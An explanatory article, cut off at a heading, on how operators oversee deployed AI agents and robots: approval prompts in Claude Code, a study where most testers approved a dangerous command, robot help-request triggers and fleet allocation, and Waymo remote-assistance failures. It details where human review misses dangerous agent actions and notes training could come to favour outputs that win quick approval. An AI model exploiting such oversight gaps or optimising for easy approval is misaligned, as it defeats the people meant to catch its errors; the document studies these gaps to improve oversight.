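# Human feedback from operators during deployment: how it helps and where it fails

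## Who gives feedback to a running system, and what it changes

Human feedback during deployment is information that people give an autonomous system while it is in real use. For example, a warehouse worker might free a stuck robot by remote control, a programmer might refuse a command a software agent proposed, or a customer might click a thumbs-down button. Some of these people are operators, who supervise the running system and can approve or correct its actions, stop it, or take over from it. Their responses can prevent an error immediately, and developers can also save them to train the system's next version. A response that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for the other.

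### One approval prompt, step by step

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, is a small-scale example of the whole path. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. Suppose a developer has asked for a bug fix, and the agent has edited the code and now proposes to run the project's tests. In Manual mode, the agent pauses and shows an approval prompt with a description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (npm test) and four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; no.

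Rules determine whether such a request appears. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing a directory, without asking, and users can add rules that allow a command, forbid it or always call for a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several paid plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier model reviews proposed actions and sorts them into safe and risky. Users on those plans who want to approve each command themselves now have to select that option.

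Once a prompt appears, a person has to attend to it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. A test in a practice environment gave stronger evidence of it. When a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers blocked it. Part of the explanation is approval fatigue, in which people examine requests less carefully after approving many of them.

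A yes or no gives the model little information unless the developer adds a comment. After a yes, Claude Code runs the command and then passes the comment to the model. After a no, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues the task. A no without a comment ends the agent's turn.

The immediate effect is that the tests either run or don't. Choosing "Don't ask again" also saves a rule in a settings file, so matching commands in that code repository run without a prompt, even in later sessions. This changes the system's behavior without any training. The program around the model enforces the new rule, while the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay the same.

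Feedback may also change the model's weights later, depending on the type of account. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company trains new models on data from consumer accounts that have the relevant setting switched on, including Claude Code sessions. It does not train on commercial customers' code or prompts unless they have agreed. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a commercial user can give that agreement by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which may release chats and coding sessions for training. A low score on the short survey about how a session is going may feel much the same to the user as a thumbs-down, but survey answers can never be used for training. Anthropic's data terms have no separate rule for answers to approval prompts.

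Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses feedback from users to update its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into scores, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the result for regressions before releasing it.

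### Controlling the action and supplying the data

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of feedback, real-time oversight and systemic oversight. Real-time oversight halts or corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's AI-written report. Systemic oversight changes the system itself, as when a designer notices that performance has declined over many cases and retrains the model.

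The same feedback can sometimes help a system with its current task and improve later versions. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), an operator watched a robot arm do jobs such as inserting gears and packing coffee pods, and took over with a hand controller whenever the arm was about to fail. Together, the operator and robot completed every task. The researchers also trained the arm's next version on the recordings, giving extra weight to the operator's corrections, and over three rounds the operator had to step in less. Takeovers work so well here because they show the right action as well as marking the robot's own action as wrong. Each task had only one operator, so the results may partly reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk.

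When a developer rejects an agent's command at the approval prompt without giving a reason, the rejection is fully effective as control because the command does not run. But it is poor training data, because a trainer who finds it in a log cannot tell whether the developer thought the command was dangerous, pointless or just badly timed, or what the agent should have done instead.

Feedback that is informative but late is also common. Cursor measures whether an agent's edits are still in the codebase later on, which is decent evidence that they were useful but comes much too late to stop a bad edit.

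An operator's approval can be misleading as training data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that if developers treat a tired person's quick approval as evidence of success, training will favour whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. They describe this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it in a deployed product.

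### Before, during and after the action

People usually call all such arrangements "human in the loop." Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the phrase covers roles as different as an annotator who answers a learning system's repeated requests for labels and a manager who could in theory override a hiring algorithm. They propose a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing.

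When a system needs approval before an action, it cannot act until a person agrees. When a person only monitors it, the system acts unless they interrupt. If the operator steps away, the system that needs approval stops, while the monitored one keeps running unwatched. An older and influential scale of levels of automation places these arrangements next to each other, as level 5 (the computer acts if the human approves) and level 6 (the human has a limited time to veto). Baum and Laux object that this makes a difference in kind look like one more small step.

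Review afterwards can change only future behaviour. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers, which the students have already received. This type of review differs from monitoring because the person cannot step in before the result takes effect, not because more time has passed. If a bank held a day's automated decisions until someone had checked the batch, the checker could still stop any of them, so Baum and Laux would class that as monitoring with a delay. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) applies the same standard to agents, treating a question that comes after an irreversible action as a notification that gives the person no control.

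People also steer systems by setting limits in advance and revising them with experience, as the "don't ask again" rule does on a small scale. One person may steer the same machine in several of these ways. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can influence emergency braking only through its settings. Coding agents also mix these types. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user approves a whole plan before work starts and can still interrupt while the agent carries it out.

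With experience, users move from approving each action towards monitoring. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions auto-approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. But we would expect some rise once people stop catching problems at the approval prompt, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

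### Operators, end users and annotators

The operator of a coding agent is usually also its user, who has to supervise the agent while trying to get the work finished. End users of other products may not supervise the system at all. Someone who keeps or deletes a suggested line of code is doing their own work, and the developer infers feedback from that choice. This feedback is implicit, while a deliberate rating or correction is explicit.

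Paid annotators work for the developer, mostly before release, and have no task of their own at stake. They follow written instructions to label or compare outputs that the developer has picked, and can see two answers to the same question side by side. An operator sees one proposed action in the middle of other work and rarely finds out what the alternative would have done, but knows what the task was for and has to deal with the result.

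Developers can choose their annotators and test cases before release, but feedback during deployment comes from whoever responds, about whatever the current version does. If that feedback changes the system, the next round of feedback will be about the changed system's behaviour. This loop doesn't occur when data is collected only once, before release.

### Some machine-learning terms

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. In the systems covered here, it is usually a neural network that takes in the current situation, such as camera images or the text of a session so far, and assigns probabilities to possible actions. Training a policy means adjusting the network's weights, and the main training methods differ in the goal of that adjustment.

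Imitation learning trains a policy to copy a person's behaviour. The developer records what a skilled person did in each situation and adjusts the policy until it gives those actions high probability, which is how the robot arm learned from takeovers. Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations. The policy acts, the outcome receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes actions that led to high reward more likely.

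In a game, the score can serve as that number, but no formula measures whether a piece of code is what the user wanted. In learning from human preferences, people compare two outputs and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. A deployed system can use feedback that is easier to collect, such as a point for each accepted suggestion and a penalty for each complaint. In this setting, the reward signal is the number, computed from people's feedback, that training tries to increase.

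Distribution shift occurs when a deployed policy meets situations that its training data lacked. For example, a robot trained in simulation must work with real joints, which have more friction than simulated ones and wear over time. Jackson and colleagues write that, for coding agents, the computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is much harder, which is their main reason for training on real use.

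### Where the practice comes from

Supervisory control is the oldest of three lineages. Its researchers have studied for decades how people oversee automation in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. Their best-known finding is an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more the machine does, the more the operator loses the skill and awareness needed to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is now happening to people who supervise AI agents. In this tradition, operators intervened to control the machine, not to teach it, and an autopilot of Bainbridge's day did not learn from a pilot's override.

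Interactive machine learning involved people directly in training. In active learning, for instance, the system picks the examples it is least certain about and a person labels them. Roboticists extended the idea to correcting a robot while it moves, as with the robot arm above.

The third tradition is preference training. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated agents from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. Developers of language models later adopted the method, paying annotators to compare written answers. Today's agents draw on all three traditions, often through a single user. That user is expected to catch errors, as a control-room operator would, and their clicks may also become training data.

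### The case for learning after release

Most systems trained by reinforcement learning stop learning once they are deployed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this "train-then-fix" and argue against it in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They accept that it worked for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and for other landmark systems. Those systems had environments that did not change or were easy to simulate, or they ran only briefly.

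Their argument concerns what they call measurable deployment, which has two conditions. The system's limits of capacity, time or data keep it from finding the best possible policy, and a signal of how well it is doing continues to arrive after release. In such a setting they see four sources of change:

- The system's own actions alter its surroundings. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like.
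- The surroundings change for outside reasons, such as the seasons, the market or ageing hardware.
- People change what they want from the system, for example after a new regulation.
- Situations turn up that no finite training phase contained.

No fixed policy stays best under these conditions, so a system that ignores the incoming signal performs worse than it could. In the paper's simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly gathers friction, the fixed policy eventually fails, while a policy that keeps learning copes. The paper excludes cases such as a checkers program that has solved the game and has nothing left to learn.

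Much of the evidence comes from two commercial systems. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matched drivers to riders and kept updating itself from the outcomes. Before the full rollout, Lyft measured the effect by alternating between policies in live operation, and it credited the system with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. The other system is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step, and it reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

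If both of Cursor's figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers saw fewer unwanted ones. That is a real improvement, but it is weaker evidence for never-ending learning, because Cursor compared a new model with its predecessor, and a single round of retraining on the same kind of data might have done as well.

Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that fixed policies are safer because developers can test them thoroughly before release. They argue that a fixed policy either degrades as the world changes or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. This shows that deployed systems need updating, but not that they should update themselves without human approval. Periodic retraining started by engineers meets the same need. They accept such retraining as a legitimate form of learning and object mainly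 that it ties the timing and direction of updates to human judgement, which may be a safety advantage. As precautions, they advise practitioners to monitor constantly and keep a fallback policy ready.

Late in the text, the paper limits its position to deployments where the signal "exists and can be trusted", which is the condition that matters most for human feedback. It counts click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback. These numbers reliably record what people clicked, but whether a click also reflects a judgement depends on how carefully the person looked, and most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through.

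## How a system decides when to ask for help

An operator can help a running system only if a person or the software detects that it needs help. With human-gated help, the operator watches and decides when to step in, as the person beside the coffee-packing robot arm did. With system-gated help, which roboticists call "robot-gated," the software checks its own situation and asks for help. Approval prompts are a simple form of system gating, using rules that depend only on the type of action. Roboticists have developed methods that instead continually estimate how likely the machine is to go wrong.

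Human gating relies on the operator's judgement and does not require the machine to assess itself. However, one person can watch only a few machines, and attention declines over long periods. System gating frees the operator for other work between requests, but a machine gets no help if it doesn't detect that it is in trouble.

### What triggers a request

One common trigger is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same job. Each network trains on a different random sample of a person's demonstrations. The networks learn nearly the same behaviour where demonstrations were plentiful, but their outputs diverge where they have to extrapolate. In a familiar position, five networks might output gripper movements of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 cm, a variance of 0.004 cm². In an unfamiliar one, they might output 3, −2, 0, 4 and −1 cm, a variance of about 5.4 cm².

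Novelty is the distance between the current situation and the training data. It is hard to measure directly when the input is a camera image, so *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from ensemble variance, which is how much several trained networks disagree about what to do. This estimate can be wrong. If the demonstrator sometimes went left around an obstacle and sometimes right, the networks may disagree in a familiar place. They may also all make the same mistake in an unfamiliar place, because they learned from the same person's data.

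A familiar situation can still be difficult, such as bringing a fork close to someone's mouth, so ThriftyDAgger has a second trigger, the predicted risk of failure. Another network estimates how likely the robot is to finish the task from its current state with its proposed action. In training, a state that reaches the goal counts as 1, and the target for any other state is the network's own estimate for the next state, multiplied by a discount slightly below 1. Over many examples, high estimates spread backwards from the goal to the states that lead to it. The risk score is 1 minus the estimate. It is not a literal probability of failure, because the discount also lowers the estimate for states that are far from the goal.

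Some failures are much more serious than others. A robot that runs out of time can start again, while one that has fallen over may need a person to pick it up. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to predict these "constraint violations," states from which the robot can't continue without a person. To get examples for training, the researchers ran a weak policy in simulation, which produced 376 falls in 19,625 recorded steps for a walking humanoid but only 47 drops in 19,954 steps for a robot hand holding a cube. They then repeated the rare cases until these made up a quarter of each training batch. Nobody could collect taxi crashes on public roads this way, so a predictor for a taxi would have to rely on simulation, near misses and past accidents.

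### Setting the threshold from a budget

Each of these scores needs a threshold above which the robot asks for help. Choosing one by hand is awkward because a variance of 0.3, say, has no obvious meaning. In ThriftyDAgger, the operator instead states their availability as a budget, the share of timesteps at which the robot may request help. For a budget of 1%, the algorithm sets the risk threshold at the 99th percentile of the risk scores for all the states the robot has visited. It sets the novelty threshold the same way, and the robot asks if either score is over its threshold.

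In a simulated task with a 1% budget, novelty triggered requests for help at 1.15% of timesteps and risk at 0.79%. Each rate is close to 1%, but together they come to almost twice that because the budget applies to each trigger separately.

The conditions for returning control to the robot are stricter than those for asking for help. The robot resumes only when its proposed action is close to what the operator is doing and its risk is below the median of past states. If the same threshold applied in both directions, a robot near it would keep switching, and the operator would have to reorient each time.

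The simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. With an operator available, the robot succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in 12 of 20 without the novelty trigger and 18 of 20 without the risk trigger. The first drop is large enough to trust, but the second could easily be chance.

Hoque and colleagues also compared the two kinds of gating with ten participants, who each supervised three simulated robots. Under system gating, participants played a card-matching game between requests. Under human gating, they watched the robots the whole time, but the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks, against 9.2 with ThriftyDAgger, which also needed fewer interventions (7.9 against 10.6). SafeDAgger, an older system-gated method that asks for help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the operator's, did worse than human gating, with 22.1 interventions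 and 3.0 completed tasks. A large difference in action may not matter while a gripper moves through empty space, but a small one can ruin a grasp. The study was small and covered one task, but it suggests that the choice of trigger matters at least as much as whether the operator or the system decides when help is needed.

A percentile threshold sets how often the robot asks for help, but that rate may not be the right one. A 1% threshold selects the worst 1% of past states, whether a tenth of that group needed help or all of it did. The rate also holds only if future conditions resemble past ones. If conditions suddenly get worse, far more than 1% of new states can exceed the threshold.

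### Many robots and few operators

When one person looks after a fleet, several robots may need help at once, and someone has to choose between them. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, learned to make this choice from the operator's own decisions. An operator first managed four robots, few enough to watch properly, while the software recorded which one the person controlled at each moment. A network then learned to give each robot a score based on its state. The model assumes that the operator picks a robot with probability

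exp(its score) / (sum of exp(score) over all robots).

With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the four robots have chances of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Since each score depends only on that robot's own state, the same network can rank a much larger fleet.

An operator who is busy with one robot may neglect another that also needs help. A classifier trained to separate "intervened" from "did not intervene" would label the neglected robot's state as safe. A model that learns from comparisons avoids this mistake. In a simulation with 12 robots, it matched a simulated operator's true preference 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the classifier.

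Twelve people then tried the system with 12 simulated robots. The teams did significantly better when the software switched the person to the top-scoring robot every 15 timesteps than when people chose for themselves. In a pilot, the researchers only highlighted the suggested robot, which tended to confuse participants. The learned priorities differed between people and would include any bad habits a person had. The method also always has the operator controlling a robot, even when none needs help.

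Fleet-DAgger allocates several operators across a fleet of robots. At every timestep it gives each robot a priority and sends available operators to the robots with the highest priorities. A robot with a priority of zero gets no operator, even if one is idle. In the version that Hoque and colleagues recommend, robots that have already violated a constraint come first, because they can do nothing until a person resets them. Robots with high uncertainty, measured by ensemble variance, come next, followed by robots at risk of a violation. During an initial period, however, fallen robots wait while operators demonstrate the task to other robots, because the policy is still so weak that the fallen robots would soon fall again.

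To compare allocation methods, the researchers defined return on human effort (ROHE):

ROHE = E[ (M / N) × Σ rₜ / (1 + Σ hₜ) ]

Here M is the number of operators, N is the number of robots, rₜ is the total reward the fleet earns at timestep t, and hₜ is the number of operators helping at that timestep. E means the average over possible runs, and the 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps. Apart from that 1, the formula is the reward per robot divided by the helping time per operator.

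Suppose 100 robots with 10 operators complete 700 tasks, worth one point each, and use 5,000 operator-timesteps of help. The researchers count human time in hundreds of timesteps, so ROHE is 0.1 × 700 / 51, or about 1.4. If the fleet completed only 400 tasks but used 1,000 operator-timesteps, ROHE would rise to 0.1 × 400 / 11, or about 3.6. The measure can therefore favour a fleet that rarely asks for help, even if it completes fewer tasks. Something similar happened in the robot-hand task, where a method that prioritised only uncertain robots had a high ROHE early on despite very few successes. ROHE also doesn't account for the severity of a failure unless the designer builds that into the reward. The paper acknowledges that a safety-critical fleet might need a different objective, such as minimising violations.

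The main experiments simulated 100 robots and 10 operators over 10,000 timesteps, with three tasks: making a humanoid walk, making a four-legged robot walk, and turning a cube with a robot hand. The recommended method achieved up to 8.8 times the baselines' return on human effort (ROHE) and completed more tasks during the run. But the simulated operators were programs already trained to do the task well. They never tired, and they moved between robots instantly with full knowledge of each situation.

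The allocation of help also made less difference to what the robots learned than the headline figure suggests. After the run, the researchers tested the learned policies without remote control. Humanoids trained with the priority order completed 771 walks, compared with 746 for those trained with random allocation. On the cube task, random allocation did better, with 7,360 successes compared with 6,033 for the priority order.

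In a physical test, two of the researchers remotely supervised four robot arms that pushed cubes across a table. The priority order again did better, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that a person may choose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes. The policy then appears uncertain about which to copy, even though either would work and it needs no help.

Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of simulated operators. In the walking tasks, 50 operators achieved little more than 25 did. A single operator spent all its time resetting fallen robots, because they failed faster than it could reset them.

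### When requests arrive faster than answers

The same limit applies to any fleet. Suppose each of 100 robots asks for help twice an hour and each request takes an operator 90 seconds. That is 200 requests and 300 minutes of work per hour, which fully occupies five operators. Four operators can answer only 160 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 40 every hour. After one hour, a new request waits about 15 minutes, and after two hours about 30.

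Five operators have just enough capacity for the average load. But requests come irregularly, and without spare capacity the operators can't make up the time they lose in quiet spells, so the queue tends to grow. Six operators can keep up and are busy 83% of the time. More than half of requests still have to wait, and the average wait is 53 seconds.

Lowering the threshold for asking makes the robots more cautious and increases the number of requests. The table gives the average wait before an operator responds, calculated with the Erlang C formula that call centres use. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around 90 seconds.

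| Requests per robot per hour | 6 operators | 7 operators | 8 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 53 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 2.2 | 141 seconds | 27 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 2.4 | keeps growing | 55 seconds | 16 seconds |

With six operators, 10% more requests make the average wait more than two and a half times as long, and with 20% more, the operators cannot keep up. The extra requests are the ones the system rated least in need of help, but they delay urgent requests as much as minor ones unless the queue is ordered by priority.

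The assumption that robots need help independently of one another matters most in an emergency. Six operators who spend 90 seconds on each request are enough for 100 robots on an ordinary day, but if one event makes all 100 request help at once, the last robot waits 24 minutes for an operator.

### A confident system that never asks

All these triggers depend on the system's estimate of whether it is in trouble. If the system wrongly estimates that it is not, it doesn't ask for help, and the operator has no reason to look. A car whose training data included only yellow school buses might classify a white one as a delivery van with high confidence and drive past. Hoque and colleagues note that their risk score is reliable only near the states it was trained on, so ThriftyDAgger relies on the novelty trigger everywhere else. In those other states, it won't ask for help if the ensemble's networks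 agree on the same mistake.

Calibration can help with part of this problem. A system is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens, so that about 2% of the cases it rates at a 2% chance of failure do fail. Suppose a robot asks for help whenever its predicted chance of failure is above 5%. In 1,000 cases it predicts 2% and doesn't ask, but 100 of them fail. After comparing predictions with outcomes, the developers can convert a raw score of 2% into 10%, so that the robot asks in all such cases. In another 1,000 of them, operators would have a chance to prevent about 100 failures but would also get about 900 unnecessary requests.

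This correction cannot separate the 100 failures from the 900 successes, because they all have the same score. Separating them requires a better estimator. The correction also wouldn't change which cases the robot asks about under a percentile threshold like ThriftyDAgger's, because rescaling the scores leaves their order unchanged. But the developers would learn from the rescaled scores that the budget was too small.

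Calibration is also an average over the cases the developers checked. A car could be well calibrated across all junctions and still be badly overconfident at the few with a school bus, or lose its calibration when conditions change. To check calibration, developers need to know what happened when the system did not ask, and failures in those cases may go unrecorded. They can have operators review a random sample of confident decisions, but this uses the same scarce operator time. In the 100-robot fleet, one random check per robot every five hours adds 10% to the number of requests.

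### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis use system-gated help on public roads. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars generally stop and ask for remote assistance when unsure. At Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, remote agents answer specific questions rather than watching the cars continuously, and the driving software can use or reject their advice.

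Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43. If every car were driving, each could receive at most 84 seconds of help per hour. The imaginary robots that ask twice an hour need 180 seconds. Whether 84 seconds is enough depends on how often the cars ask for help, which no company has made public. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies it questioned, including Tesla, Zoox and Waymo, refused to disclose the figure.

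The companies were more open about network delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to agents in the United States and 250 to agents abroad, who make up half of its remote workforce. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Delay matters a great deal when a person steers remotely, which Tesla allows at up to 10 miles per hour. When a stopped car requests help, network delay is only a small part of the response time. The response time also includes the wait for a free agent and the time the agent takes to understand the scene, neither of which is covered by these figures.

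On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed responses. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area stood still for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. The car eventually drove on in 96% of these cases, but someone may have had to move it by hand in up to 64 others. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that it is hard to separate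 the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut itself.

Koopman called it an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The way help was allocated may also have been a problem. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Fleet-DAgger also assumes independence.

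Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively." In effect, this raises the threshold for requesting help. It should shorten the queue of requests in the next blackout, but the cars will also make more decisions without a human check, so safety depends on them being right in cases where they would previously have requested help.

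A remote operator's prompt answer can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes an example from Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

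The trigger worked, since the car stopped, detected its own uncertainty and asked a relevant question. But the car was already obeying the law by standing still, so asking made the outcome worse. The companies had all assured Senator Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but here it did not. The agent was in Michigan, so the overseas staffing he criticises cannot explain the error. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

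A month before the incident, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after earlier school bus violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that the US road safety regulator had opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. This type of inquiry examines whether a recall was adequate.

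## Why operators miss errors they are asked to catch

The remote agent in Austin gave the wrong answer to a clear question about a school bus. A request for help is useful only if the answer is right, and people often miss errors that the request shows them directly. The main controlled evidence for coding agents is Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, in which only 143 of 1,053 paid testers blocked a plainly dangerous command.

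### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic recruited the testers for a coding study through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. The dangerous command appeared once, partway through each session, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

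Testers caught 13.6% of the commands, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the total from 937 to 943 and still missed 110.

The overlap between the commands testers blocked and those the automated check caught also suggests that some testers were reading the prompts. Testers blocked 15% of the commands the check caught (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Random refusals would have blocked about the same share of each. Some commands were apparently harder for both people and the software to recognise as dangerous.

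Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but it explains few of the misses. At the early rate, 83% of testers would still have approved the command, compared with 86.4% in the experiment. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was randomized. If it wasn't, people who click through prompts quickly may have been overrepresented among those who had already seen 50.

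The testers had little to lose, and developers whose own passwords are at risk might look harder. But people who know that someone is evaluating them usually take more care. Survey evidence gives little reason to think that real stakes solve the problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing so more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. Careful code review didn't reliably carry over to approving actions either. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The answers were self-reported,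 and the sample was not representative.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The vendor's role in recording the answers reduces this conflict of interest a little. More seriously, the article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the automated check refused. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The experiment is good evidence that people in this setting rarely stopped a dangerous command, but much weaker evidence of how often working developers would stop one, and it can't show why the testers failed.

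### What the approval rate hides

Suppose a coding agent makes 10,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and its operator catches dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%. On average, the operator blocks 1.4 of the dangerous requests and approves 8.6. The overall approval rate barely reflects these misses, as a comparison of several imaginary operators shows.

| Operator | Dangerous commands approved | Safe commands refused | Overall approval rate |
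|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches all the danger, refuses 3% of safe commands | 0 | 300 | 96.9% |
| Catches 13.6% of the danger, refuses 3% of safe commands | 8.6 | 300 | 97.0% |

Anthropic reports that real users approve about 97% of requests. If dangerous commands are very rare, an operator who catches all of them and one who misses most of them can both approve requests at about that rate, because it depends almost entirely on how they treat safe commands. To tell whether review works, a manager has to know which commands were dangerous, and in ordinary use nobody has a complete list.

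### Poor discrimination or a habit of saying yes

In signal detection theory, an operator finds every command suspicious to some degree and refuses those above some threshold. Dangerous commands generally seem more suspicious than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. An operator can therefore have a low catch rate either because dangerous commands seem too similar to safe ones or because the threshold is too high.

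Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two clusters, measured in standard deviations. It describes how well the operator can tell danger from safety. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the clusters, and a positive value means that the operator leans towards approval. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of dangerous commands refused) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of safe commands refused):

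d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 13.6% becomes about −1.10. Since Anthropic published a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, its result fits very different combinations of the two quantities:

| Assumed share of safe commands refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |
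| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.09 |

Testers who refused 13.6% of both dangerous and safe commands could not tell the two apart at all. Testers who refused only 0.1% of safe commands could tell them apart fairly well but approved nearly everything. The 3% figure matches the rejection rate in real use, but that rate comes from different people, who reject commands for many reasons besides danger.

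How to improve the catch rate depends on this distinction. Operators with a d′ of 1.99 could catch 54% of dangerous commands if they were willing to refuse 3% of safe ones, but operators with a d′ of 0.78 would have to refuse 25% of safe commands to catch as many. Urging the second group to be stricter would mostly produce interruptions, and better information would help them more.

There is evidence of both problems. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players missed 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35% of commands that went outside the task, such as one that reads stored credentials. They approved the familiar-looking command "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time, although a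 log just above the prompt showed that its script sent data to an outside server. Someone who approves out of habit, without reading, would miss all of these equally often, so the large differences point to poor discrimination.

Players in the game also showed fixed habits. About 7% approved every prompt. Although 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time.

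The average player caught two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. About 34% of the game's commands were threats and the players knew to look for them, whereas each tester encountered one without warning. The commands and the time pressure also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports from real use and traces 105 of them partly to failures of user review.

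In 80 reports, the user had switched off approval prompts or allowed everything in advance, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the user got a prompt but could not judge it because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the script contains. Incident reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often review succeeds.

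### Rare targets

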